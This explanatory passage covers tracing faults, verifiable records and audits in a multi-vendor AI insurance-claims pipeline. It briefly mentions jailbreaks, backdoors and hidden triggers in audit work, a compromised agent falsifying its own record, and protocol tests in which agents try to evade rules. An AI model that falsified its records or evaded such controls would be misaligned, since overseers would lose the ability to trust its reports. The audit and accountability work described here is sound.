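*TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) distinguishes between the origin of a fault, the first deviation that appears in the trace, and the symptoms that follow. When a fault starts in an outside component, its origin may not appear in the trace. If vendor C's agent gave a bad opinion because its parts database was out of date, the first deviation the insurer can see is the opinion. The insurer can therefore trace the fault only as far as C's agent, and only C can trace it further.

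Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that investigators can't tell from a finished log whether something caused the failure or merely accompanied it. They want investigators to restore the system to a point mid-run, change only the suspected cause, and let the run continue. For the insurer, that would mean restarting the claim after span 3 with 4,200 in place of 42,000.

But vendors A and D may have changed their models since the claim, and the insurer can't make their machines repeat the same random choices. Pakhomov and Nijkamp accept that exact replay may be unavailable for hosted models, and it was unavailable on the one hosted service they tried.

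A correction may also leave traces of the original error. To restart just before the payment call, the insurer may have to send back the planner's encrypted reasoning from earlier steps. It can change the amount in the readable messages to 4,200, but the encrypted text may still contain 42,000. If vendor C's agent stored the first request, it may also treat the second as a duplicate.

Replay can mislead even without a hosted model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp used a test environment in which tools failed at random and a fixed program, rather than a language model, chose the actions. They took snapshots of the environment at 24 points and restored each one five times, using the original run's random seed (the number that starts a sequence of random choices). The five copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time,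 and at 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

The snapshots had recorded the state of the environment but not the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that position too, every copy matched the original. The final result was the same in every case, so comparing only outcomes would have missed the problem. Five reruns of the insurer's claim may therefore agree with each other and still all differ from the original run.

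### Repeating the claim

Even if the insurer can't replay a run exactly, it can still compare how often failures occur. It needs its stored inputs and a dummy payment function that keeps the tests from moving money.

The insurer could first resend the invoice image to H's service many times. If the reader returns 42,000 in most attempts, the misreading is easy to reproduce. Even if it never does, the reader could still have misread the invoice the first time, because a model that misreads it once in 50 attempts has a 67% chance of getting it right 20 times in a row (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). At that error rate, the insurer would need 149 attempts for a 95% chance of catching at least one error.

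The insurer could then run the rest of the pipeline 20 times with the reader's original figure of 42,000 and 20 times with the correct figure of 4,200. Suppose the pipeline overpays in 18 of the runs with 42,000 and in none of the runs with 4,200. The misread figure clearly leads to overpayments, and the two exceptions show roughly how often the reviewer model catches it. Without the runs using the original figure, the insurer wouldn't know whether the correction had helped or the failure had just not recurred.

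Even an irrelevant change to a request may alter a model's output. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's REFLECT method inserts a repair message into a recorded conversation and reruns the agent. As controls, it also tries a placebo message and a repair at the wrong step. As a similar control, the insurer could correct the spelling of the garage's name in some runs and leave the amount unchanged.

The corrected figure should also arrive by the same route as the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which researchers placed the same wrong claims in a model's own thoughts or in messages from users, tools or memory. Moving the claims changed the rate at which models openly corrected them by 23 to 93 percentage points. If the planner received 42,000 as a tool result, the insurer should supply 4,200 as a tool result too, rather than typing it into the instructions.

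Replay has brought only modest gains in benchmarks so far. Chen and colleagues had a method propose up to three suspected errors, correct each one in a rerun and check the next three steps. Accuracy in identifying the faulty step rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, and accuracy in identifying the faulty component barely changed. They stopped after three steps because random variation accumulates in longer reruns, so their test shows that a correction improved the next few steps, but not that the task would have succeeded.

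### Replacing one component at a time

The insurer can also keep the claim the same and change a component. *CARE* (2026), which concerns customer-service agents, recommends varying the model, its instructions and its tools independently where feasible. If the tests can't isolate a cause, the failure keeps the label "multi-cause or unknown".

Suppose the insurer had rewritten the invoice reader's instructions a week before the overpayment. It could test both H's service and its own copy of vendor B's weights on 200 invoices with known totals, using first the old instructions and then the new ones. The results might look like this:

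| Misread invoices out of 200 | Old instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| H's service | 2 | 14 |
| The insurer's own copy | 2 | 3 |

The full table shows that the trouble arises mainly when H's service and the new instructions are used together. H may, for example, shorten long instructions before passing them to the model. Testing only one of the two changes would suggest that the other was at fault. The insurer can fix the problem by restoring the old instructions while it asks H what its service does.

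A successful replacement doesn't prove that the old component was faulty. If a more expensive model reads every invoice correctly, it may be better at reading blurred photographs produced by the insurer's own app. It may also be impossible to test vendor A's planner fairly by replacing it, since another model would need different instructions to do the same job.

### Injecting known faults

With fault injection, an engineer causes an error on purpose and follows it through the system. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that injects faults where agents exchange messages or call tools and models. It can delay, drop or shorten a message, make a call time out, or return a malformed reply. It marks the fault in the trace, so an engineer can compare the faulty run with a normal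 one span by span.

The tests used one-second delays on 30 programming tasks, with each task run five times per condition. In a simple system with two agents, a delayed model call added about 1.05 seconds to the whole run on average, and a delayed message between the agents added about 1.3 seconds. In ChatDev, a larger system whose agents discuss software in several phases, a delayed model call added 48 seconds on average and a delayed message 59 seconds. The medians were much lower, at about 14 and 7 seconds, so a few very slow runs pulled the averages up. Some of the difference may be ordinary variation, because ChatDev's agents don't have the same conversation twice.

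The insurer would care more about wrong amounts than about delays. It could take 100 old claims, multiply each invoice total by ten as it passes from the reader to the planner, and record where each error stops. Vendor C's agent might flag 70 of the prices, but the planner might act on only 20 of those flags. No single component's error rate would show this weakness.

Planted errors can also test an attribution method, since the insurer knows where each one started. The benchmark Who&When Pro applies this idea to 12,326 labelled failures, each containing one injected error. If a method blamed the planner for 60 of the insurer's 100 planted errors, nobody should use it to settle a dispute with vendor A. Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, so a good score would be less conclusive than a bad one.

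These experiments can show that H's service often misreads such invoices, or that D's model usually approves the result. Either finding can make one explanation of the overpayment much more likely than another, but the experiments cannot recreate the exact run in which the insurer overpaid.

### Cause, blame and liability

Finding the cause of a failure means working out what would have happened if a component had acted differently. Blame also depends on what the component, or the people behind it, should have done. If the garage's printer left a comma too faint for most readers to notice, the invoice reader may have caused the overpayment by missing it, even though it performed as well as anyone could expect.

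Chen and colleagues' definition partly covers this, because it considers which component was supposed to catch the error. Vendor D might reply that it sold the insurer a model for checking the tone and completeness of letters. If the insurer used that model to compare amounts without testing whether it could, naming the reviewer model identifies where the last chance to catch the error was missed, but the insurer made the poor decision.

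Automated methods choose among the steps in a log, so they can attribute a failure to the reader, the planner or the reviewer, but not to a missing rule. If no rule required a comparison with the invoice total or a phone call about a large payment, the log has no span for the missing check.

*Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) uses broader categories, including the agent, its authority, its environment and the governance around it. A reviewer can name a primary cause and contributing ones. If two systems have conflicting records of whether a parcel was shipped, the reviewer can leave the case contested instead of counting it as the agent's failure. For the overpayment, the insurer could record the misreading as the primary cause, and the approval and the missing payment rule as contributing causes.

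Legal responsibility is a separate matter, which contracts and the law decide. If H's contract promises only to run vendor B's weights unaltered, the insurer would bear the loss from a misread figure even if every test pointed to the reader as the cause. Wang and colleagues describe DCFA as a diagnostic aid and not "an automated mechanism for judgment or accountability". A label from such a method could still help the insurer decide which company to approach first and which records to request before that company deletes them.

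## Records that two companies can both rely on

Suppose the insurer asks vendor C for its records of the disputed claim, and they don't match the insurer's. The planner had asked C's agent whether 42,000 euros was a normal price for the repair. The insurer's log shows the reply "usual price 42,000", which seems to confirm the amount. C's log shows "usual price 4,200", which would have been a clear warning. Both entries have the same trace identifier, so the companies agree that they refer to the same message.

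It's possible that neither company is lying. C's agent may have returned 4200.0, and the insurer's gateway may have dropped the decimal point before writing its log. Or C may have logged the figure before a final formatting step changed it. But either company could also have edited its entry after hearing about the overpayment, and an outsider couldn't tell whether it had.

### Logs for debugging and records for a dispute

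Engineers use a debugging log to repair their own system. They trust whoever wrote it, and it can serve that purpose even if someone corrects it or deletes it after two weeks. Evidence has to meet a higher standard, because someone who trusts neither company, such as an arbitrator, must be able to use it.

In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) argues that most monitoring of agents fails this standard because the party that acts also writes the record. A compromised agent can leave out steps or invent them, and the company that runs it can rewrite the record before anyone else reads it.

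*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) gives a strict definition of what an agent's record should achieve. Someone first chooses which actions the record must cover, such as all tool calls. The record must then contain an entry for each one, with the agent's identity, the inputs and outputs, and the action's place in the order. If anyone, including the operator, later denies or alters any of this, a checker must be able to detect it and find the altered entry.

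Including every action is the hardest requirement to meet. Hashes and signatures protect existing entries, but they can't make C write an entry.

### Hash chains

In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it:

hash(n) = H(entry n, hash(n − 1))

Here H is the function that calculates the hash. Suppose C recorded its reply to the insurer as entry 813, and its log has since grown to entry 1,313. If C changes the figure in entry 813, that entry's hash changes, which changes the hash of entry 814 and of every later entry.

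C could recalculate all 501 hashes, which would take a computer well under a second. The chain therefore helps only if someone outside C already has one of the later hashes. If C sent the insurer its latest hash every hour, it could secretly rewrite only the entries made since the last hash it sent. The insurer would learn practically nothing about C's other customers from the hashes.

In the dispute, a hash that C sent on the evening of the claim could show only that C had not changed "4,200" since then, not that C's agent had sent 4,200. If C's software recorded the wrong figure at the start, the chain would preserve the mistake. C could also keep two chains and show each to different people.

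### Signatures

A digital signature is a code that connects a message to a key. C keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. C's software uses the private key to calculate the signature from the exact text of a message. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but can't produce a valid one for a different text without the private key.

If C signs only its log entry, the signature shows that C stands by its own account. As Reid and colleagues note, signed records do "not prove the action happened" but commit the signer to their accuracy. If C instead signs the reply as it sends it, the insurer receives a signed reply that it could not have made itself.

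| Signed reply that the insurer can produce | What an arbitrator can conclude |
|---|---|
| 42,000 | C's key signed 42,000, so C's log is wrong or records an earlier version |
| 4,200 | C gave the warning, and the figure changed inside the insurer's systems |
| Both | C's key signed two replies, and the arbitrator needs to know their order |
| Neither | The two logs still contradict each other |

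Some systems use a similar-looking code that takes less computation. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a design for controlling what agents may do, in which the user and the gateway share one secret key. The shared key lets the gateway reach a decision in microseconds, but it also means the gateway could have made any of the codes itself. *aiAuthZ* acknowledges that its audit record convinces the operator but not an outside adjudicator who distrusts the operator. Ordinary encrypted web traffic has the same weakness, so a recording of it wouldn't settle the dispute either.

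*InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents from different organisations, makes a stronger claim for signatures. It keeps each agent's private key in a separate piece of software, the kernel, so the agent's own code can't forge a signature. The paper claims that a valid signature therefore shows that the agent performed the recorded action, unless someone compromised the kernel. This seems too strong for a dispute between companies, because C might run the kernel as well as the agent, and a well-protected key can still be used to sign a wrong figure.

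### A receipt with two signatures

C's signature on its reply protects the insurer but not C. If the reply was 4,200, the insurer could delete it and claim that it had never arrived. A receipt signed by both companies gives each of them something to show:

1. The insurer's gateway sends the question with a random identifier and signs both.
2. C's agent replies. C signs a receipt with the identifier, a hash of the question and a hash of the reply.
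3. The gateway calculates the same hashes from the messages it has. If they match, it adds the insurer's signature and returns the receipt to C.

If something had changed the reply on its way to the gateway, the hashes would differ at step 3, and the insurer could hold the payment. If the gateway dropped the decimal point after step 3, the receipt would still cover the reply C sent, and the insurer would have to look for the fault in its own systems.

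Figuera describes one existing tool, Signet, that has added signing by both sides. A tool server signs its responses with its own key, so the record no longer depends on the calling side alone. In several other receipt systems Figuera reviews, the agent's platform or a gateway the operator controls does the signing. An arbitrator should therefore ask who holds the key before giving a signed record much weight.

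The procedure can fail at the end if the insurer reads C's opinion but never returns the countersigned receipt, which would leave C without proof of delivery. C could reasonably refuse further requests until the receipt arrived.

A complete receipt proves that this message passed between the two companies, but not that 4,200 euros is the usual price or that C's agent looked anything up. Even attested hardware would only add proof of which software produced the figure.

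### A log that neither company runs

The companies can also send a hash of each receipt to a third party, which adds it to a Merkle tree like CoIn's and returns the time and the neighbouring hashes. Independent witnesses also sign each root to stop the third party from showing different trees to different people.

The insurer could use such a log without C's help. If it had deposited a hash of its own log entry within a minute of C's reply, it could show that it had recorded 42,000 long before anyone knew about the overpayment. That would show that it hadn't edited the entry later, but not that it had recorded the correct figure in the first place.

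In Figuera's own design, Sello, the called service writes the record. The agent carries an authorisation token that includes its owner's public key. The service signs a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the input and output. It encrypts the receipt so only the owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log. Vendor C would write the receipt for the planner's call, and the insurer could find it later through the token.

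Sello uses the log's clock, not the time written in the receipt, to decide whether a key was still valid. A thief who steals one of C's keys after C has cancelled it therefore can't get a new receipt accepted by backdating it.

The log can't reveal a receipt that nobody submitted. Figuera also accepts that a service could collude with the agent's operator. Numbering the receipts between two companies would help the insurer notice omissions, such as having numbers 411 and 413 but not 412. It would not help if C left a call out of the numbering.

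### Joining the two halves

Reid and colleagues call the condition behind this dispute cross-organisational opacity. Neither company can inspect the other's agents, and each company's logs, identity system and monitoring stop at its own boundary. Counterparty opacity is worse, because a company can't establish in advance who the other party is, what its agent can do or what it intends, and no authority vouches for it. The insurer has a contract with C, but if the planner had picked a price checker from a public directory, the insurer might not know whom to ask for a log.

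For organisations that work under shared rules, Reid and colleagues recommend an identity system that links every agent to an organisation the others can check. Each organisation signs the record of its own agents' actions, and a shared log makes tampering evident. The rules should also name an arbitrator and set standards of evidence, because otherwise each side can keep claiming its own agent acted correctly.

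They also recommend that both agents issue a structured acknowledgement of the terms before a transaction, and that a clearance period leave time to cancel it. With a one-day clearance period, software could have compared the insurer's acknowledgement with the other company's and found the different figures. The delay alone wouldn't have saved the insurer, which noticed nothing until the end of the month. These recommendations come from an analysis of risks, not from a trial.

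Two organisations may read the same field differently even when they share a format. Reid and colleagues give "deadline" and "authorised" as examples. C and the insurer might both sign the same "usual price" even though C's figure excludes tax and the insurer assumes that it includes tax.

Two accurate records may also fail to show how events connect. *From Conversations to Commitments* (Eberhardt and Habiba, 2026) describes a buyer who accepts a supplier's revised offer after a compliance check on the original offer. The logs contain the check and the acceptance, but nothing shows that the check covered the accepted version.

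In this design, each reply includes the hash of the record it answers. Vendor D's approval would then identify the draft that D's model reviewed, so nobody could later present the approval as covering a different amount.

### Which claims need outside proof

Few of the insurer's records need this much protection. Li and Xia (2026), in *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries*, propose a test for individual claims. A claim needs records that outsiders can check if it meets all three of these conditions:

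- Its validity depends on evidence or authority that more than one organisation controls.
- Someone has to rely on it without letting the party that makes the claim also control all the evidence.
- People must still be able to check it after a failure, a withdrawn permission or a dispute.

The statement "C's agent returned 4,200" meets all three conditions. An ordinary log is enough for "The payment was within the insurer's own limit" as long as only the insurer relies on it, because that statement then doesn't meet all three.

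For claims that meet the test, Li and Xia propose a trust-evidence envelope. It starts with a fixed description of the task, the organisations involved, and who will rely on the record for what purpose. Each organisation then adds statements about permissions, decisions and actions, and none can overwrite another's. The insurer and C could both file their figures, and the contradiction would remain visible until someone with the authority to do so resolved it.

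One of their scenarios closely resembles the price check. An agent in one organisation delegates part of a task to an agent in another, which may call a third organisation's tool. The first organisation wants to know that every step stayed within the permission it gave, and that the result came from those steps. It can't verify this from its own log. The envelope would need a statement of permission for each hand-off and linked records from each organisation. For the insurer, that could mean a record from the company whose parts database C's agent queried.

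Without that record, C could invent the query and sign an account of it. Li and Xia call this evidence laundering, because the valid signature makes a false account look trustworthy. A receipt from the database company could show that C invented the query, unless that company was colluding with C. If no independent record exists, Li and Xia would mark that part of the account as uncertain.

They also propose a test procedure called TaaS-Eval, after their term "Trustworthiness as a Service". The testers establish the correct answers before each run, using sources outside the system under test. They then plant problems, such as altered, missing, outdated or repeated records. A separate checker with no access to the system's private state decides whether to rely on each record, reject it, mark it uncertain or escalate it.

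The system must pass four gates, and a high average score can't make up for failing one:

- It must verify the agent's identity and its permission for the task.
- It must connect each decision to an effect that the testers can observe.
- Its records must lead the separate checker to the expected verdict.
- It must handle missing, outdated and conflicting records as the test plan requires.

In one planted problem, which closely resembles the insurer's dispute, a company signs a false report that an independent record contradicts. The checker must not rely on the report, even if its signature is valid.

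The scoring also counts missing records as failures. Suppose a test requires 200 valid records, the system leaves out 10, and the checker accepts 180 of the other 190. The success rate is 180 ÷ 200, or 90%, although the checker accepted about 95% of the records it received. Li and Xia built no prototype and report no measurements, so it is not yet known whether any system could pass.

### TrustTrack and MPAC

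Two other proposals specify what agents from different organisations should record. *From Cloud-Native to Trust-Native* (Li, 2025) proposes TrustTrack, in which agents sign logs of their own behaviour. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) presents a protocol for agents that change shared data on behalf of different people or companies.

| | TrustTrack | MPAC |
|---|---|---|
| What it records | Each agent's inputs, actions and outputs, with a reference to its declared policy | Planned and completed changes, conflicts, and who resolved them |
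| Who must adopt it | Every company that runs an agent, with a ledger they share | Every participant, with a coordinator they all accept |
| What exists | A design and a list of log fields | Two working implementations with 223 tests |
| What the researchers measured | Nothing | Coordination speed, in one run |

Under TrustTrack, each agent has a permanent identifier and publishes a signed policy stating the limits on what it may do. Each log entry includes the identifier, a hash of the policy, the action, the time and a signature. The agent's software groups the entries into batches and puts their hashes on a shared ledger that is hard to alter.

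This wouldn't settle the dispute. C's agent would sign an entry for sending 4,200, the insurer's planner would sign one for receiving 42,000, and the ledger would preserve both. TrustTrack lets an entry refer to the other agent but doesn't require that agent's signature. Li calls the paper a "vision proposal and protocol blueprint". In its comparison, only TrustTrack gets a tick in every category, but Li was assessing a design that nobody had tested.

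MPAC might have prevented the dispute. In MPAC, agents announce what they plan to change, and a coordinator checks for overlaps and puts the changes in a single order. Each completed change includes hashes of the data from before and after the change. If the planner and C's agent shared a small claim file, C's agent would enter "usual price 4,200" in it. If the planner then tried to change the file using an outdated copy, the coordinator would reject the change.

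Qian and colleagues wrote one implementation in Python and another in TypeScript, and the two exchanged messages without differences in format. Of the 223 tests, 66 were attempts to get around the rules, such as having an agent appoint itself as arbiter.

For the speed measurement, three agents reviewed a change to a program. They took 131.76 seconds working one after another with simulated human mediation, and 27.38 seconds working in parallel with MPAC. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the speedup came from the protocol rather than from working in parallel. It also doesn't test whether MPAC's records would convince an arbitrator.

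Qian and colleagues assume an honest coordinator and list verifying signatures across organisations as a remaining gap. If the insurer ran the coordinator, C would have to rely on a record kept by its opponent. For this dispute, a plain receipt with two signatures would be more useful than either proposal and much easier to introduce.

### Cost and confidentiality

At seven calls per claim, 2,000 claims a day would produce 14,000 receipts. Sending each one to an outside log could be expensive, but the insurer could put each hour's receipts in one Merkle tree and send only the root, for a total of 24 entries a day.

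The surrounding work would probably take more effort than the signatures. Li and Xia expect companies to put work into protecting keys, keeping formats compatible, storing the records and handling challenges, though they give no figures. The companies must also keep the original messages, because an arbitrator can't work out from a hash what a lost message contained. The insurer could begin with the few hand-offs that affect an amount of money, provided it didn't describe the whole pipeline as covered.

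Confidentiality limits how much the companies can share. Eberhardt and Habiba considered an airline that books stranded passengers into three competing hotels. No hotel may learn the others' terms, so each can read only its own exchange with the airline. The shared record becomes three separate two-party records, and only the airline can connect them.

The insurer would be in the same position as the airline. Vendors A, C and D have no reason to read one another's messages, so an arbitrator who wanted the complete record would depend on the insurer to assemble it. The signatures would let the arbitrator check each part of that record, but not detect parts the insurer left out. Eberhardt and Habiba still see a possible benefit inside the airline, where an agent that joins late or restarts could rebuild the earlier decisions from the records. They specify an experiment to test this but report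 no measured benefit.

Publishing only hashes doesn't always keep a message secret. If C's reply consisted of the words "usual price" and a whole number of euros, anyone could hash that reply with every amount up to 100,000 and quickly find the match. Adding a long random number to the message before hashing it prevents this, as long as the number stays secret. Encryption, as in Sello, protects the rest of the receipt.

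Eberhardt and Habiba built their system on the AT Protocol, the protocol behind the social network Bluesky. They warn that deleting a record doesn't remove the copies others have already received, so the insurer should keep policyholders' details out of any such record.

### Why a vendor might refuse to sign

A vendor that signs every reply gives its customers evidence they could use against it. Without a signature, the vendor can answer a complaint by questioning the customer's log. Figuera acknowledges that services have no reason to issue receipts today, and Li and Xia add that the company that pays to produce evidence may not be the one that benefits. They also expect large providers to impose their own formats, while smaller companies may lack the means to check what they receive.

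A vendor whose replies are usually right could still gain from signing them, especially if it is often blamed for mistakes in its customers' software. If C's agent really returned 4,200, a signed receipt would clear C in minutes, and the insurer would know to look for the error in its own gateway. But the vendor would also have to accept the receipts that proved it wrong.

The insurer probably has a better chance of persuading C, a specialist that may need its business, than vendor A, which serves many customers on the same terms. The insurer should ask before it signs the contract, because once 37,800 euros are missing, C will want to check its own records before agreeing to sign anything.

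## Audits, contracts and legal duties

Before the insurer renews its contract with vendor C, it could pay an auditor to test C's agent and the other three components. Even if all four pass, the pipeline could still pay ten times too much.

### Four passes and a wrong payment

Auditors can assess one model or agent against the standard for its own job (a component audit) or assess the final behavior of the assembled system (a pipeline audit). A pipeline audit also covers the hand-offs between components, the harness and the operator's own rules, because these affect that behavior.

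Suppose an auditor gives the invoice reader 500 invoices and checks that each returned amount matches the printed one. The reader returns 4,200 euros as "4200.0", which is correct, so it passes. The auditor then gives the planner 500 claims with amounts written like "4,200". The planner removes the punctuation in its payment calls and pays 4200, so it passes too. Vendor C's agent judges prices sensibly, and the reviewer model reliably compares drafts with invoices.

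Once the insurer connects the components, the reader returns "4200.0". Vendor C's agent finds the price normal, the planner's draft repeats it, and the reviewer model approves the draft because the amount is right. The planner then drops the decimal point in the payment call, and the insurer pays 42,000. The auditor had never tested the planner with an amount in the reader's format. Running one test claim through the whole pipeline would have revealed the error.

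An auditor cannot calculate the pipeline's error rate from the components' scores. If each of the four components handles 98% of claims correctly, their errors are independent and any error makes the payment wrong, about 92% of payments are right (0.98⁴). At 2,000 claims a day, about 155 would be wrong. The actual number of errors could be much lower because the reviewer model is there to catch them, or much higher if there is a mismatch between formats.

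Component audits are still useful. A vendor can commission one audit and show it to every customer, and a fault is easier to locate in one component than in a chain of them. But a model that reads accurately could still fail in a badly assembled pipeline, and a strict payment rule could limit the harm from one that reads poorly.

Audit certificates may also do little to explain an overpayment. Solozobov distinguishes compliance evidence, which shows that a company followed a process, from governance evidence, which lets someone reconstruct a decision and judge whether the process was adequate for the risk. The company has to record governance evidence at the time of the decision. The four certificates would be compliance evidence, but to explain the payment, the insurer would need a record of the exact text "4200.0" passing from one component to the next.

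### The argument for deeper access

An auditor who can only send queries may miss faults inside a component. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* makes the case for deeper access, roughly in these steps:

1. An auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs and has to guess which ones matter. Ordinary test sets have missed jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and backdoors, which are hidden triggers.
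2. One bad reply proves that a fault exists, but no finite number of good replies proves that there is none, unless the auditor makes further assumptions.
3. Queries don't let an auditor study the parts of a service separately. A refusal, for example, may come from the model or from a filter in front of it.
4. Explanations based only on inputs and outputs are often misleading, and the reasons a model gives for its answers tend not to match how it produced them.
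5. Access to a model's internals and development records allows stronger methods. Auditors can calculate which inputs are most likely to make it fail, look for particular concepts in its activations, train it further to bring out dormant abilities, and trace faults to the training data.
6. Developers can provide this access while keeping the risk of leaks low.

The paper makes a milder claim than its title, concluding that white-box access and development records allow much more scrutiny than queries alone, and that auditors should state what access they had.

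The first two steps are hard to dispute. The fifth matters most, and in 2024 it was better supported for image models than for language models. An auditor can adjust a pixel gradually, but text consists of separate tokens, which makes the calculations harder. The paper acknowledges that some of the most effective attacks on language models involved people writing or guiding the prompts. Researchers developed some of the strongest attacks against GPT-4 and Claude 2 on an open model and then tried them on the closed ones, which an auditor with black-box access can also do. The paper also describes methods for interpreting a model's internals as imperfect and hard to scale.

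In one of its examples, an auditor uses those methods to check whether a model panders to users' political views. Queries alone would only let the auditor collect examples of even-handed answers, but with access to the model's activations, the auditor can also test whether the activations reveal that a user is conservative or liberal. If they don't, the auditor has stronger evidence that the model won't adapt its answers to the user's politics. The insurer's auditor might use the same approach to test whether the planner treats people from poorer districts more harshly.

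How much access an auditor needs depends on the question. Queries are enough to estimate how often the invoice-reading model misreads ordinary invoices, but they are a poor way to rule out a rare phrase that makes the planner approve any amount.

### Leaks, trade secrets and on-site visits

Vendors have good reason to worry about this access, because anyone who copies the weights has the product. They may also doubt it is necessary. While lobbying on the draft EU AI Act in 2021, Google claimed there would always be better ways to verify a system than direct access to its source code. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* calls this claim unsubstantiated and proposes technical, physical and legal safeguards.

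A vendor could run the auditor's methods on its own servers and return only the results. The auditor could also develop tests on a mock model with mock data, then send them to the vendor to run on the real model and data. Some results would still reveal too much. For example, a small subset of the weights is probably harmless, but the products of weights and activations might let someone reconstruct the model. Vendors would therefore need a way to object to a request, and someone would have to rule on the objection. The paper treats the design of such a service as an open research problem.

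A vendor could instead invite auditors to a secure room on its premises. The paper cites as a precedent the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. On-site work costs more than a restricted service but gives auditors more freedom. The paper leaves open whether AI developers could enforce their security rules on visiting auditors as well as they do on employees.

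Financial auditors already work under confidentiality agreements, agreed terms for each engagement and rules against conflicts of interest. The paper adds that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass on know-how, because AI companies recruit from one another. This argument answers the worry about trade secrets well, but it is less convincing for model weights, since a single leaked copy can't be recalled.

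Researchers and lawmakers have since proposed narrower forms of access. CoIn, for example, lets an auditor sample hidden reasoning without reading all of it. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the EU AI Act, gives the AI Office, a body of the European Commission, new powers over some AI systems. The office can inspect a company's premises, appoint independent auditors, and order the company to provide access to its system and explain it. These powers belong to a regulator, so a customer's auditor can't use them.

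### What the operator's auditor can conclude

The insurer's auditor will probably have black-box access to the models and full access to the insurer's own logs and instructions. A vendor's evaluators are better placed to judge a model because they can examine it much more closely, but they don't have the insurer's invoices, harness or other components, so the auditor is better placed to judge the payments.

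Suppose the auditor runs 300 typical claims through the pipeline and every payment is right. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of 300 correct payments in a row would be about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰). The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. At 2,000 claims a day, there could still be up to about 20 wrong payments daily. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the auditor would need about 3,000 claims without an error.

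This conclusion covers only claims like those in the sample and the versions the auditor tested. Reid and colleagues distinguish capability, the ability to succeed under given conditions, from reliability, the ability to succeed consistently over repeated trials, so the auditor should test some of the claims several times.

As with identity tests, the auditor should keep the test invoices secret so that vendors can't prepare for them.

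An auditor might fairly conclude, "In 300 claims from September, every payment matched the invoice. The auditor had ordinary customer access to the models of vendors A and D and to host H's service. For the methods of vendor C's agent, the auditor had only the vendor's written answers." The auditor could not conclude that the planner has no hidden triggers or that the pipeline will work after vendor A's next update.

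### An audit plan for the insurance pipeline

For these tests, the insurer would remove policyholders' details from old claims and use a dummy payment function.

| Part | Question | Evidence | Method | Strength of conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice reader | How often is the total wrong? | 600 invoices with totals that staff have checked | Send all of them to H's service and to a copy of B's weights | Strong for similar invoices |
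| Planner | Does the payment call contain the amount the planner received? | Stored claims and payment calls | Write 50 amounts in each of four formats and run each 5 times | Strong for the formats tested; weak on causes inside the model |
| Price checker | Does it object to absurd prices, and on what basis? | 100 repairs with known prices; C's records, if C agrees | Ask about each repair at the normal price and at ten times that price; inspect the sources of 10 past opinions | Moderate on behaviour; weak on methods without C's records |
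| Reviewer model | Does it reject wrong amounts? | 200 correct drafts and 200 with planted errors, all with invoices | Count missed errors and mistaken rejections | Strong for the planted errors; moderate for natural ones |
| Whole pipeline | Does the right amount reach the payment function? | 300 complete claims | Run each from invoice to payment call | Strong for typical claims, until a component changes |
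| Records | Can someone reconstruct a past claim? | 5 old claims picked at random | Request each company's records and put them together | Strong on gaps found; weak on events nobody recorded |

It makes sense to test the whole pipeline first. If many payments are wrong, component tests can show where to look. They are still useful when no payments are wrong, because they may reveal weaknesses that other components happened to hide.

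If the reader misreads 6 of the 600 invoices, its measured error rate is 1%, but with a sample this size the true rate could plausibly be from 0.4% to 2.2%. The insurer could therefore expect 8 to 44 misread invoices a day before any check catches them. If the copy of B's weights misreads the same six, the cause is more likely to be the model or the insurer's instructions than H's service.

The planner's test takes 1,000 runs and must include the format the reader uses among its four. If the planner turns "4200.0" into 42,000 in all five runs, the auditor has found a fault that anyone can reproduce without knowing anything about A's weights, and the insurer could correct the format that afternoon.

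If the reviewer model misses 20 of the 200 planted errors, its miss rate is about 10%. If it also rejects 4 of the 200 correct drafts, staff would have to look at about 40 good claims a day. An auditor who tested only bad drafts would not detect these wrongful rejections.

Vendor C's agent is the hardest to judge. It may object to every inflated price in the test, but the auditor would have only C's word that its opinions come from current data. C might agree to show an auditor the database entries behind ten past opinions under a confidentiality agreement. That would take perhaps an afternoon and wouldn't require C to share its prompts or its whole price list.

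The records test checks for gaps between systems. Solozobov describes how evidence is lost at the boundary between a model's output and a fixed rule, because different systems log the two in different formats and keep the logs for different periods. For example, the insurer might still have last spring's approvals but not the drafts they referred to.

Running the 300 complete claims one after another, at 29 seconds each, would take just under two and a half hours. The insurer could easily repeat that test after each change to a component, provided someone tells it about the change.

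### What a contract can secure

A promise to give notice of model changes is of little use unless the contract defines what counts as a change. A vendor can alter the model's weights, hidden instructions or safety filters, and a host can compress the model. With 30 days' notice and access to both versions, the insurer could run its test claims on the new version before losing the old one. For security fixes too urgent to wait 30 days, the contract could require same-day notice.

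A fixed version protects the insurer from unannounced replacements only until the vendor retires it, so the contract should guarantee that the version stays available for a minimum period. The contract with host H can specify the hash of vendor B's weights and the permitted settings. The contract with vendor A can probably specify only A's own name for the version. A failed identity test could later support a complaint, but it wouldn't prove a breach.

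Vendors, like the insurer, must keep their logs for longer than it takes to discover an error. A vendor that deleted its logs after 30 days might have lost the records of the overpaid claim by the time the insurer called, so six months would be much safer. The contract could also require a vendor to stop deleting records of particular requests once the insurer reports a dispute. A vendor under a zero-retention agreement can't produce old logs, so the insurer has to decide for each component whether zero retention or access to old logs matters more.

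Incident reports should identify the affected requests. If vendor A reported only that "some customers" received faulty replies in March, the insurer would have to search a month of claims. With a list of reply identifiers, it could find the affected claims in minutes. The contract should also define what counts as an incident, which might include serving the wrong model, unauthorised access to data and the failure of a filter.

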